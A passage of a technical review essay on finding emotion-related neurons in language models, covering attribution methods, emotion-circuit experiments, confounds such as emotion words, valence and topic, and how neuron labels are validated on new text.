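$$\mathrm{Attr}_j = g_j \int_0^1 P'(\alpha g_j)\, d\alpha \;\approx\; \frac{g_j}{20} \sum_{k=1}^{20} P'\!\left(\tfrac{k}{20}\, g_j\right)$$

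Dai and colleagues scored neurons with integrated gradients and kept those that scored more than a fifth of the top score on most of the prompts that worded the same fact differently. This left about four neurons per fact. Zeroing them lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. When the researchers chose neurons by activation alone, zeroing them lowered the probability by only 1.5%. Two facts of different kinds shared almost two of these highly active neurons on average, but only 0.09 of the neurons chosen with integrated gradients. So the most active neurons tend to be active regardless of the fact.

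The formula changes one neuron at a time. This BERT model has 36,864 feed-forward neurons, so 20 steps for each neuron on nine prompts would take about 6.6 million gradient calculations. Dai and colleagues report an average of 13.3 seconds per fact, so they presumably changed many neurons together. In that case, each score is a neuron's share of a joint effect, which is not exactly the effect it has alone.

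*Truth Neurons* (2025) applies integrated gradients to truthfulness in general, so the method could in principle work for anger too. The filter would need more care than it does for Dublin, where differently worded prompts have little in common apart from the fact. Angry texts might all contain words for anger, however they are worded, and the filter would then keep neurons that detect those words.

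### Where first-order estimates go wrong

Integrated gradients is expensive on large models, so researchers often use a single slope, which gives a first-order estimate. In attribution patching, they run the model on two matched texts and compute

$$\hat I_j = (g'_j - g_j)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial g_j}$$

where $g'_j$ is the neuron's activation on the second text and $M$ is the output of interest, for instance how strongly the model prefers the label "anger" to "disgust". To get the true effect, they would have to give the neuron its value from the second text and run the rest of the model again. This is called activation patching. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and each would need its own run. Attribution patching takes three passes for all of them together.

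Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons why the estimate misses important components. One is a flat region like the one in the example above, and the other is cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large, it comes to −9.9, and the estimated total is only 0.1.

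Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the size of attribution patching's errors. For the five components with the largest true effects in Llama-3.1-8B, the average error was about 20% of the full range of effects on two tasks and 53% on a third, which tested factual recall. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by the estimate. Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to the way later layers respond to the change.

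First-order estimates seem more reliable for neurons than for attention heads. When Zhang and Wang added a second-order correction, the error fell by 72–90% for attention heads but by only 2–7% for neurons measured after the activation function. They take the small gain as a sign that the output depends almost linearly on these neurons. Another encouraging result is that, in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), integrated gradients and a one-pass method called RelP agreed on 44 of the top 50 neurons for a grammatical task in Pythia-1b. The paper warns that its scoring gives too little weight to neurons that act through later feed-forward layers, and that the alternative may credit two neurons for the same effect.

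RelP freezes the parts of the network that make it nonlinear, such as the attention weights, at their values on the current text before computing the slopes. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used it on Llama-3.1-8B and found that about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb form. So a ranking by slopes can probably produce a good shortlist of emotion neurons, but none of these tests involved emotion, and the neurons on the list would still need to be ablated.

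The choice of comparison may matter more than these numerical errors. For grammar, Arora and colleagues compare a neuron's activation on "The parents" with its activation on "The parent". For emotion, comparing "I am absolutely furious" with its obvious match, "I am absolutely delighted", changes both the emotion and the emotion word. A neuron that detects only the word "furious" would then get full credit, even if every estimate were exact.

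### Discounting neurons that recur

Some neurons contribute to almost any answer. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, turned questions about school subjects and facts in several languages into multiple-choice questions, so that Llama-2-7B had to answer with a single letter. They scored neurons with integrated gradients, applied to the linear input of each gated neuron. For each question, the neurons above a threshold formed a cluster. They then multiplied a neuron's score by

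$$\mathrm{ica}_j = \ln \frac{N}{n_j + 1}$$

where $N$ is the number of questions and $n_j$ is the number of clusters that contain the neuron. Search engines use a similar discount for words that appear in many documents. With the 552 school questions, a neuron in 100 clusters gets a factor of 1.70, and one in five clusters gets 4.52. If their original scores were 0.02 and 0.01, the discounted scores would be 0.034 and 0.045, so the rarer neuron would overtake the other.

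Finally, Chen and colleagues removed every neuron that appeared in more than 30% of the clusters. Some of these neurons promoted option letters such as "B", and others promoted punctuation or common words such as "and".

To test the result, they changed the selected neurons and divided the effect on the questions they came from by the effect on unrelated questions:

| Selection | School subjects, zeroed | School subjects, doubled | Languages, zeroed | Languages, doubled |
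|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most active neurons | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Without the discount | 1.1 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 6.5 |
| With the discount, common neurons kept | 1.8 | 2.8 | 8.5 | 10.4 |
| Full method | 5.6 | 4.4 | 36.0 | 41.2 |

Without the discount, zeroing the neurons for a biology question hurt the model's performance on unrelated questions roughly as much as on the biology question. Tests that ask a model to pick one of six emotion labels can have the same problem, because some neurons help produce a label of any kind.

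But recurrence across clusters is a crude guide for emotions. If there were one cluster for each of Ekman's six emotions, a neuron that contributed to all four negative ones would get a factor of $\ln(6/5) \approx 0.18$, compared with 1.10 for a neuron in a single cluster. This discount helps only if we want to exclude negative tone. It also misses correlates of a single emotion. A detector of the word "furious", for example, would contribute to anger alone and keep the higher factor.

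### The emotion circuits in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*

Wang and colleagues used direct contribution to look for neurons that help a model express emotion. They had GPT-4o-mini write 20 neutral scenarios for each of eight areas of everyday life, such as work and housing, and give each scenario a good, a neutral and a bad outcome. They banned explicit emotion words from the resulting 480 event descriptions. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct then replied to each event six times, with instructions to express a different emotion each time. GPT-4o-mini judged that 98.85% of the replies matched the requested emotion.

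They computed the emotion directions separately for each layer, using the residual stream at the last token before the model's reply. For each event, they subtracted the average over the six emotions to remove what the event itself contributes, and they scaled each direction to length 1.

They checked the directions by steering. They removed the instruction, added a direction in layers 11 to 20, and tested the model on 480 new events written in the same way. The replies matched the chosen emotion 91.22% of the time, but only 67.71% for surprise.

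They then ranked the neurons in each layer by their average contribution to that layer's emotion direction. They put the emotion instruction back in the prompt and zeroed the top 2 to 128 neurons in each of the 28 layers, at the last token only. They measured the effect by adding up the projection on the emotion direction over all the layers. In Llama, most of the drop in this total came from the first two to four neurons per layer, and zeroing more neurons lowered it little further. Wang and colleagues conclude that a few neurons dominate emotion expression.

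They also tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and there the curve does not level off:

| Neurons zeroed per layer | Change for anger | Change for happiness | Change with random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −100 | −153 | −0.3 |
| 4 | −171 | −260 | −0.4 |
| 32 | −498 | −474 | −3.1 |
| 128 | −657 | −636 | −9.8 |
| 512 | −837 | −796 | −41.7 |

Zeroing four neurons per layer had 24–41% of the effect of zeroing 128, depending on the emotion. Wang and colleagues describe this as the same pattern as in Llama, but the first few neurons account for much less of the total effect than they did there.

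### What the ablation could show

A bigger problem with the measure is that an ablation in the same layer can't test it independently. Zeroing the neurons with the largest contributions to a direction and then measuring the projection on that direction only repeats the ranking. In the three-neuron example, zeroing neuron P lowers the projection from 1.09 to 0.49. It has to fall by 0.60, because that is P's contribution by definition.

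The random control does not help. Wang and colleagues averaged ten random draws and found almost no effect, but we would expect this from the arithmetic anyway, because most neurons contribute little to any given direction and positive and negative contributions partly cancel.

Later layers could provide real evidence, since they might amplify or offset the change, but the residual stream also carries the missing contribution forward. The emotion directions in layers 21 to 25 typically have a cosine similarity above 0.90 with one another (1 means identical). If P is in layer 21, removing it therefore lowers the projection by roughly 0.6 in each of these five layers, and by close to 3 in the sum, even if no later neuron responds. One would have to subtract this carried-over part to learn how the rest of the model reacts.

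The best evidence would be the text the model writes with the neurons switched off. Wang and colleagues report only projections for this experiment, so they have not shown that the model needs these neurons to write an angry reply.

The ranking may also include neurons that have nothing to do with emotion. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on every text and an alignment of 0.2 with anger. It contributes 1.0 to the anger direction, more than P does, and would rank high. But it contributes the same amount when the model is about to write a happy reply. This happens because the ranking uses activations measured from zero, while the emotion directions come from differences between emotions.

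The enhancement test gives better evidence that the selected neurons respond to emotion. For each neuron, Wang and colleagues calculated the difference between its activation under one emotion and its average activation under all six. They then removed the instruction and added these differences to the top-ranked neurons. A neuron with the same activation under every emotion has a difference of zero, so adding it changes nothing. The projections rose, so at least some of the selected neurons respond to the requested emotion.

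In Qwen, enhancing the top two neurons per layer raised the summed projection by 28 to 82, depending on the emotion, which is 28–41% of what zeroing the same number of neurons removed. The two experiments use different prompts, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is what one would expect if much of the ablation effect came from activation that these neurons have under every emotion. Like the ablation effect, the increase follows from arithmetic, because adding activation to well-aligned neurons raises the projection.

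### Controlling the emotion of a reply

Wang and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from the model's behaviour. They assembled a "circuit" of neurons and attention heads for each emotion. They nudged the output of each attention or feed-forward part along its emotion direction and measured the change in the model's final state to decide how many components to take from that part. They chose 560 components in total, with a minimum from each part and more from the influential ones. Then they added the activation differences to these components and had the model write without any emotion instruction.

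In Llama, 99.65% of the replies matched the chosen emotion, compared with 91.22% for steering and 98.96% for simply asking. Nearly two thirds of the advantage over steering comes from surprise, where the match rate rose from 67.71% to 100%. Changing a limited set of components is therefore enough to give a reply a recognisable emotional style.

This result is weaker evidence about the neurons, because Wang and colleagues changed the attention heads at the same time. They report no replies generated by changing only the neurons, or by changing the same number of random components. The judge was also lenient. GPT-4o-mini was given the intended emotion and asked whether the reply's style matched it, so a reply that was both angry and disgusted could count as a success for either emotion.

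Results were much weaker in Qwen, even after they doubled the strength:

| Emotion | Asked for | Steered | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 95.83% | 0.60% | 18.33% |
| Sadness | 87.29% | 4.90% | 56.66% |
| Fear | 93.54% | 0.00% | 40.62% |
| Disgust | 88.33% | 3.70% | 100% |
| Happiness | 90.83% | 93.30% | 86.67% |
| Surprise | 94.17% | 92.60% | 94.79% |

The circuits averaged 66.18%. Wang and colleagues suggest that steering fails for the negative emotions because safety training makes Qwen resist them. But Qwen produced angry text almost every time it was prompted to, so any resistance would have to apply to changes in its activations and not to angry text. More simply, the method may have found the wrong components, or the wrong strength, for this model.

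Success also depended on whether the event's outcome was good or bad. Qwen's anger circuit succeeded on 7.5% of the good outcomes and 39.38% of the bad ones, and its sadness circuit succeeded on 31.87% and 95.62%. These differences are hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' claim to have found a mechanism that works independently of context.

The choice of attention heads in Qwen is also doubtful. Removing one random head per layer lowered the summed projection by 129. Removing the top-ranked head instead lowered it by less for every emotion except surprise. Removing eight selected heads per layer, however, lowered it more than removing eight random ones.

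### What the emotion direction encodes

The event descriptions contain no emotion words, but the instruction names the emotion. For any one event, the six prompts differ only in that word, so every difference between the model's activations comes from it. In a summary for lay readers, Wang and colleagues instead argue that the differences can only come from the emotion mechanism, because the input texts contain no emotion words.

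For example, a probe at layer 0, the first layer, separated the six emotions with a perfect score. The last token is the same in all six prompts, so its vector starts out identical. The first attention part can then bring in information from earlier tokens, but only the tokens of the emotion word differ between prompts. At this depth the model has hardly begun to process the event, let alone plan an angry reply, so the probe must be detecting a trace of the emotion word.

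By the middle layers the direction may well represent more than that. It could include preparation to write in a certain style, as well as the model's general representation of anger. Successful steering shows that the direction influences the reply, but not which of these it represents. If the direction carries the effect of the instruction, adding it may just restore the effect of the instruction that the experimenters removed.

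*Valence–Arousal Subspace in LLMs* also links emotion directions closely to words. It recovers axes for valence and arousal from emotion steering vectors and finds that projections onto these axes correlate with human ratings of 44,728 words. The paper proposes "lexical mediation" to explain the effects of steering.

The neuron ranking has the same problem, since a neuron whose output weights align with a trace of the word "anger" will score well. One could check this by eliciting the emotions without naming them, for example by telling the model to reply like someone whose neighbour has just scratched their car on purpose. If anger directions computed from several such prompts matched the original one, and the same neurons ranked highest, the word could not be responsible for the ranking.

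## What else changes in a text when its emotion changes

When a text goes from neutral to angry, an emotion word is the most obvious change but rarely the only one. Compare "He has parked in my space" with "He's parked in my bloody space AGAIN!!!" The second version adds a swear word, capitals, exclamation marks and the fact that he has done it before, but no word for anger. A neuron that is inactive on the first version and active on the second could be responding to any of these differences, or to the anger they convey together.

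### Emotion words and the words around them

In "She was livid when she saw the bill", the word "livid" names the emotion. Such words get into datasets partly because of how researchers collect texts. Wegge and Klinger (2023), in *Topic Bias in Emotion Classification*, point out that many emotion datasets come from keyword or hashtag searches, so a post can end up in the anger set because it contains an anger word. Language models also name emotions when they write emotional text, even when told not to. *World Properties without World Models* sorted stories by their word vectors, using stories that Ogunlana had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write for a replication of Anthropic's work on emotion vectors. The model was told not to name the emotion, but 493 of the 1,300 texts it generated were removed, almost all because they named one.

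Removing the emotion words from a text leaves the words that usually occur near them. Anthropic's researchers also banned emotion words from their stories. Their sample story for "desperate" is about a man who faces arrest and has lost his job and his wife, and *World Properties without World Models* observes that much of the story's vocabulary is typical of text about desperation. The same paper tested the effect on GoEmotions, a collection of human-written comments labelled for 27 emotions. Averages of fixed word vectors ranked a comment with a given emotion above one without it 79–82% of the time. Removing every comment that contained an emotion word or synonym lowered this only to 78–81%.

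In another test, the direction for each emotion came only from the fixed vector of its name. These directions sorted stories that avoid the name into the right one of twelve emotions 28–33% of the time, compared with 8% for a random guess. So a neuron can follow the vocabulary of anger without responding to any word that means anger, and banning emotion words from the stories rules out only the narrowest version of the word-detector explanation.

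### Valence and intensity

"The phone's battery life is poor" is negative, but not angry, sad or afraid. Valence still varies with emotion in a dataset whose list of emotions includes both positive and negative ones. Suppose a classifier can tell only whether a text is positive, negative or neither, and surprise counts as neither. On Ekman's six emotions, it would get happiness and surprise right every time and guess correctly on one negative text in four. Its accuracy would be 50%, three times that of random guessing, even though it couldn't distinguish anger from sadness.

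Emotion directions carry valence. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for four positive and four negative emotions from two small Qwen models. They trained a probe to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative from only its scores along these eight directions. The probe was right 88.66% of the time in the smaller model and 90.70% in the larger one. Removing the space that the directions span made the models worse at judging the sentiment of tweets, by 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than removing random directions with a matched effect on the activations. On sentences from film reviews, the extra loss was only 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The models therefore seem to use only a small part of the valence information that the probe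 could extract from these directions.

Researchers sometimes subtract the average of the emotions to remove what they share, as Wang and colleagues did. Four of the six emotions on Ekman's list are negative, so the average of all six contains two thirds of the negativity those four share, and subtracting it leaves a third in each negative direction. The subtraction also makes related emotions look more distinct than they are. *World Properties without World Models* describes an example from Tagliabue and colleagues' work on a "pain direction" in language models. When they built the direction by subtracting a pool of texts that included fearful and negative ones, its cosine similarity was 0.12 with fear and 0.21 with negative emotion. When they subtracted neutral text instead, the values rose to 0.58 and 0.77.

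A text can be intense without being negative, as in "The crowd screamed as she crossed the line." Wegge and Klinger note that when researchers ask people to describe an emotional episode, the answers tend to be about important, high-impact events. The neutral texts used for comparison are seldom so dramatic. In the pain research, a direction built from fixed word vectors separated pain from everyday statements with a score of 0.82–0.88, where 0.5 is chance, but the score fell to 0.66–0.71 when the comparison was with intense positive experiences. Much of what looked like a response to pain in the first comparison would therefore have been a response to intensity. The directions from the language models themselves passed both comparisons, which no one could have predicted from the word-vector results.

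### Topic

Wegge and Klinger give the example "I organized the service for my aunt's funeral," which a classifier may label as sadness because funerals are common in sad texts, although pride fits better. They used an automatic method to sort the texts in six datasets by topic, then looked for such links between topics and emotions. In ISEAR, for which people described events that had caused a given emotion, death was linked to sadness, accidents to fear, alcohol and animals to disgust, and exams to joy. In crowd-enVENT, dogs were linked to disgust and driving to fear. Keeman took the word-rich texts in *Whether, Not Which* from crowd-enVENT.

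They tested whether classifiers rely on these links by leaving one topic at a time out of the training data and then testing on that topic. On ISEAR, the classifier scored 68 out of 100 on familiar topics and 59 on the missing one. The average over five datasets fell only from 66 to 62, and the scores on fairy tales differed by one point. So topic helps most where people chose the events to fit the emotion. The ISEAR drop does not completely isolate the effect of topic, because two of the "topics" the automatic method found there were shame and fear. Leaving out the fear topic presumably also removes a lot of fear vocabulary.

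Removing the influence of topic afterwards is difficult. Wegge and Klinger trained a classifier penalised for keeping information about the topic. Its score on topics missing from the training data rose from 59 to 65 on ISEAR, but fell from 46 to 23 on a set of tweets about politics and religion, and the average over the five datasets dropped by four points. In those tweets, topic and emotion may be so closely linked that the training removed information about both.

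A better approach is to write about every topic in every emotion, as Lee and colleagues and Anthropic did. This controls the subject of a text but not the situation it describes. One of Anthropic's 100 story topics, reprinted in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), is an artist who discovers that someone has tattooed their work. An angry story and a delighted story can both start from there, so a neuron for art or tattoos would not look like an anger neuron. But the two stories are unlikely to describe the same events. In the angry story, a stranger might have stolen the design, while in the delighted one, a grateful fan might have asked to meet the artist.

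### Style and vividness

"I note that you have again failed to reply" and "u STILL haven't replied???" are both angry, but they differ widely in punctuation, syntax and register. If the angry texts come from social media and the neutral ones from an encyclopedia, a neuron that responds to informal writing will look like an anger neuron. Zheng and colleagues looked for neurons for rhetorical devices as well as emotions, which makes sense only if the two can vary independently.

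Emotional stories also tend to be more vivid than the neutral texts beside them, with more sensory detail and more happening, though this difference is harder to notice. A text can be vivid without conveying emotion, as in "The lathe peeled a bright curl of brass from the rod." *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026), a set of test texts written to avoid emotion words, therefore includes 48 vivid descriptions of things like machining and navigation, with no human stakes. A standard tool that scores sentiment by counting words rated these descriptions significantly differently from the plain neutral texts, apparently because it counted technical words such as "error" and "block" as emotional.

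### The prompt and the writer

Some correlates come from the prompt around the text under study, not from the text itself. Lee and colleagues used their six-label prompt for both the neuron search and the masking test. They do not say whether they counted activations on the tokens after the dialogue, where the model prepares its answer. If they did, some "anger neurons" may only help to produce the word "anger". Replacing the labels with letters, and changing which letter stands for which emotion from one dialogue to the next, would show whether this is the case.

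Worked examples in a prompt could have a similar effect. In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman placed two examples with emotion words before every text. When he removed them for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a probe for the eight emotions scored 0.938, compared with 0.934 when they were included, so the examples were not the source of the signal. Role-play instructions are riskier. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work by Jeong in which role-play and first-person writing prompts shifted the emotion directions, so it uses short third-person descriptions.

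Synthetic text also reflects the habits of the model that wrote it. Lee and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to keep the emotion vivid "throughout the interaction". A real angry customer also gives an order number and asks about opening hours, but a dialogue that follows this instruction leaves out such lines. If Gemini often begins angry dialogues with "Are you kidding me?", that phrase will be an excellent sign of anger in these data but a poor one elsewhere. The filter makes this worse, because it favours dialogues whose emotion is easy to identify, and Gemini helped to judge its own writing. Anthropic's researchers, quoted by Keeman, warn of the same weakness in their own data, saying that probes built from synthetic stories may favour "stereotypical or explicit expressions of emotion".

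### How a word detector passes for an anger neuron

Suppose a search uses 10,000 dialogues for each of six emotions, and "furious" occurs in 60% of the angry dialogues and 1% of the others. A neuron that detects only this word is active in 6,000 angry dialogues and in 500 of the other 50,000. When it is active, the dialogue is angry 92% of the time. If the word occurs once in each of these dialogues and all dialogues are equally long, the neuron's firing shares are 0.923 for anger and about 0.0154 for each other emotion. Its entropy is

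$$H = -(0.923 \ln 0.923 + 5 \times 0.0154 \ln 0.0154) \approx 0.074 + 0.321 = 0.395$$

The invented neuron that fired five times as often on anger as on anything else had an entropy of 1.50, so the entropy method would rank the word detector far ahead of it. An activity floor would not reliably exclude the word detector. Attention carries information forward, so the detector might stay active from the word "furious" to the end of the dialogue. If the word comes halfway through on average, the detector would then fire on about 30% of all anger tokens.

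Now take a second neuron that responds to anger itself, though imperfectly. It is active in 60% of angry dialogues, whether or not they contain the word, and by mistake in 1% of the others:

| Dialogues | Number | Word detector active | Anger detector active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry, with "furious" | 6,000 | 6,000 | 3,600 |
| Angry, without "furious" | 4,000 | 0 | 2,400 |
| Other, with "furious" | 500 | 500 | 5 |
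| Other, without "furious" | 49,500 | 0 | 495 |

Both neurons are active in 60% of the angry dialogues (6,000) and 1% of the others (500). A method that compares their activity only with the emotion labels gives them the same score, although the word detector is inactive in every angry dialogue without the word. A million more dialogues with the same proportions would let us estimate these percentages more precisely but wouldn't help distinguish the two explanations, because both predict the same percentages.

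Splitting the dialogues by whether they contain "furious" separates the two neurons. The conditional sensitivity that Pohl and colleagues define, which measures how much we can learn about anger from a neuron once we know whether the word is present, is 0 for the word detector and about 0.39 for the anger detector. But the split works only because someone thought of this word and 40% of the angry dialogues lack it. A real word detector could respond to "furious", "livid", "outrageous" and fifty other words. If 99% of the angry dialogues contain at least one of them, only 100 of the 10,000 remain for the test, and these will probably be the mildest. A genuine anger detector might not respond to them because they contain so little anger. Sorting the dialogues by vocabulary would then replace one correlate, the word, with another, intensity.

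### "Anger" or "anger or anger words"

Philosophers have long argued about a similar problem in the human mind. On a causal theory of content, a mental state is about dogs because dogs cause it. A fox in poor light can cause the same state. We would like to say that the person has mistaken a fox for a dog, but the state could instead mean "dog or fox", in which case the person has made no mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces this "disjunction problem" to a 1984 paper by Jerry Fodor. Similarly, a neuron that responds both to angry scenes and to the word "furious" in a grammar book could represent "anger", with occasional errors, or "anger or anger words", with none.

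One proposed solution counts only the causes that operate under normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view. This helps little with the neuron, because "furious" nearly always comes with anger in ordinary text, so the two labels fit equally well. Fodor's own solution, first published in 1987, is that foxes cause the state only because dogs do, while dogs would still cause it if foxes did not. For a neuron, one would ask whether it responds to "furious" only because the word usually signals anger, or to angry scenes only because their vocabulary resembles the words that usually appear near "furious". That seems the right question, but answering it requires knowing what the model would have learned from different text, and retraining a large model for every neuron is impractical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no solution has general support.

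The problem also arises with the steps between a cause and its effect. When a person sees a dog, the dog's image on the retina also helps to cause the resulting mental state, so why does the state mean "dog" and not "dog image"? A language model encounters anger only through text, so some pattern of words always lies between the anger and the neuron, even when the text contains no emotion words.

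Something can also cause a state without any mistake being involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of asking someone what kind of animal is called Fido. The question makes the person think of a dog, but they do not believe that the question is a dog. A prompt that lists "anger" among six possible labels could activate an anger neuron in the same way. That activation would not show that the model had misclassified the prompt as angry, and it would count less clearly against labeling the neuron "anger" than a false alarm would.

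### Harding's three criteria

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, makes her three conditions (information, use and the possibility of error) testable. She establishes that the activations contain information about a property by showing that a probe can predict the property from them on new inputs. To establish use, the experimenter reduces that information in the activations, leaves them otherwise unchanged, and checks that the model performs worse.

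The "otherwise unchanged" condition is hard to meet, as Harding acknowledges, because the same activations can carry information about several properties. In "The man with the children [blank] at us", a model that has to choose between "waves" and "wave" may rely both on whether each noun is singular and on how the sentence fits together, and an intervention on one could disturb the other. Anger and anger words are even harder to separate. If they always occur together in the data, any probe that predicts one predicts the other, and an experimenter cannot remove the information about anger without also removing the information about the words. The neuron then passes both the information test and the use test, whether it is labelled "anger" or "anger words".

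The possibility of error is a more useful criterion. Harding counts a representation as incorrect if it leads the rest of the model to treat the input as having a property it lacks. Suppose the neuron is active on "'Furious' is an adjective with seven letters". If the model then describes the writer as angry, and stops doing so when the neuron is ablated, the activation has worked as a mistaken sign of anger. If the model instead discusses adjectives, the later layers have not treated the activation as a sign of anger, at least not on its own. Whether the activation is a mistaken sign of anger therefore depends on what the model does with it as well as on what causes it.

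*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds the error criterion redundant for identifying beliefs, and *Representation in large language models* drops it, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not by themselves explain success and failure. The second paper also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes the resulting claims less general. For example, a study might show that a neuron represents anger for the task of choosing a label, but readers might conclude that it represents anger in any text. On Harding's account, this broader claim needs evidence from several tasks, which seems fair.

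### Are emotion words only correlates?

Some psychologists would object to treating emotion words only as something that accompanies an emotion, as this section has so far. Lisa Feldman Barrett, the best-known defender of a constructionist view, argues that instances of anger share no single expression, bodily state or brain pattern. A driver leans on the horn, a teenager goes silent at dinner, and a juror cries at an unjust verdict. People learn to group such episodes partly because they hear others call all of them "anger". In experiments that Lindquist, Barrett and colleagues published in 2006, people repeated an emotion word until its meaning temporarily faded, and were then slower or less accurate at categorising faces showing that emotion. On this view the word helps hold the category together, so a neuron that responds to the word may be responding to part of the concept.

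The argument may be stronger for language models than for people. A model has no body or childhood experience to learn from, and the word "anger" is one of the few things that very different descriptions of anger share. The researchers' own categories also come from language. Keeman mentions SuperEmotion, a large collection of emotion datasets whose makers chose their six categories because they derive from everyday emotion terms.

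Ekman defends the basic-emotion view, on which anger is an evolved response that people would have even without a word for it. On appraisal views, an emotion arises from a person's evaluation of an event. Wegge and Klinger's examples include how pleasant the event is, who was responsible and whether anyone could control it. On both views, "furious" is a label for something that exists independently of the word. Keeman also treats the emotion as separate from the word when he compares his method to clinical psychology, where researchers routinely test whether someone processes a thing separately from its name.

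The dispute mainly affects one of the four test texts from the first section, the grammar sentence, which it makes harder to interpret. A constructionist could accept some activity on "'Furious' is an adjective" as part of the anger concept, while an appraisal theorist would call it an error. But both should expect an anger neuron to respond when a man throws a report across the table and tells a colleague to get out. A neuron that doesn't respond to that scene represents at most the word, and even for Barrett the word matters because it connects episodes like this one.

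Appraisal views create a similar difficulty for situations. If anger involves judging that someone is to blame, then blame is not a mere correlate of anger, and a test that removes blame from an angry text also removes the anger. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* contrasts emotions with the situations that people describe in emotional language, but an appraisal theorist would count only some features of a situation as rivals to the emotion. For anger, these would include funerals and traffic but probably not unfairness.

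### What a separating test has to vary

To separate anger from a correlate, a researcher needs texts in which each occurs without the other:

| Correlate | Anger without it | The correlate without anger |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion word | "You read my diary, and then you lied about it." | "The paint's name is Furious Red." |
| Negative wording | "Wonderful. You've sold my bike. Thank you so much." | "The battery life is poor." |
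| High intensity | "Please don't phone this number again." | "We won! We actually won!" |
| A typical topic, such as traffic | "The bank has charged me twice, again." | "The bypass opens on Monday." |
| Capitals and exclamation marks | "I note that you have again failed to reply." | "SALE ENDS SUNDAY!!!" |
| Vivid narration | "No. Clean it up yourself." | "The lathe peeled a bright curl of brass from the rod." |

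These examples also differ in many other ways, so a proper test needs closely matched versions of each. The researcher should vary only anger and one correlate, keeping the length, characters, prompt and other correlates the same. The comparison texts should include other negative emotions, because disgust and anger share many of the neurons that Lee and colleagues found. Several writers, including humans, should produce the texts, so that one writer's favourite phrases aren't mistaken for signs of the emotion.

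A few pairs of sentences differ in emotion but have almost the same vocabulary. "The dog bit the burglar, not my son" and "The dog bit my son, not the burglar" contain exactly the same words, so their averages of fixed word vectors are identical, but a parent would be relieved by the first and distressed by the second. Changing a single number can have a similar effect, as in "My landlord has raised the rent by £5" and "by £500". *World Properties without World Models* lists Anthropic's experiments that change one quantity and little of the wording among the most likely places to find evidence about the model itself.

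No single pair of texts can hold everything but the anger fixed, because something in the text has to convey it. The researcher can only vary how the anger is conveyed from pair to pair. If a neuron responds to an insult in one text, a broken promise in another and icy politeness in a third, but does not respond to matched texts with the same words and topics without the anger, then anger explains more of its behaviour than any remaining correlate does.

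## Checking a neuron's label against new text

After a search picks out a neuron, researchers usually decide what it responds to by running the model on a large collection of texts, sorting the texts by the neuron's activation, and reading the top ten or twenty. If these are all rants about parking fines and broken promises, "anger" seems like the obvious label.

### Reading the strongest examples

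In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) compared the sentences that most strongly activated a unit in four collections: Quora questions, two sets from Wikipedia, and online novels. Their units were the 768 entries of the vector that BERT's last layer produces for a whole sentence, which are more like entries of the residual stream than feed-forward neurons. For unit 221, the strongest examples from Quora asked what a song meant. Those from one of the Wikipedia sets described historical events and began with a date, and those from the novels described somebody taking an object out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

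Any one of these lists would have supported a confident label, but each unit had about 2.5 different patterns on average across the four collections. Annotators judged lists of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top examples or a random draw. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 20 of the 25 lists for single units and 27 of the 33 lists for random directions, which mix all the units arbitrarily, but in only 4 of the 29 random draws. So a clear pattern in the top ten is no evidence that the unit has a meaning of its own.

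Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons why a unit's label may not hold in a new collection of text. The collections occupy different regions of BERT's vector space, so the most extreme sentences in a given direction differ from one collection to the next. Sentences on similar subjects lie close together, so the top ten often resemble each other whichever direction one picks. And some people see patterns more readily than others, with individual averages ranging from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per list. Still, some units were consistently related to particular words. When each unit was paired with each common word, the word became steadily more or less frequent as activation rose in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs, far more than chance would produce. Within a single collection, this happened for 23–30% of pairs.

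If a neuron is labelled "anger" based on dialogues written by Gemini, the label should also fit its activity on novels, news reports and forum posts. Even then, the ten texts on which the neuron is most active leave out any angry texts on which it is inactive, and the many texts on which it is moderately active.

### Automatic labels and simulation scores

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to write and test explanations for all 307,200 feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the procedure in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, the researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts, showed GPT-4 the 20 that activated each neuron most strongly, and asked for a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then received only the explanation and some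 further text, and guessed the neuron's activation on each token. The explanation's score is the correlation between the guesses and the true activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

Most explanations scored badly, with an average of 0.147 in layer 10. In an announcement with the same title as the paper, OpenAI reported over 1,000 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8. It warned that even these explanations could fail on unfamiliar text because they only describe a correlation.

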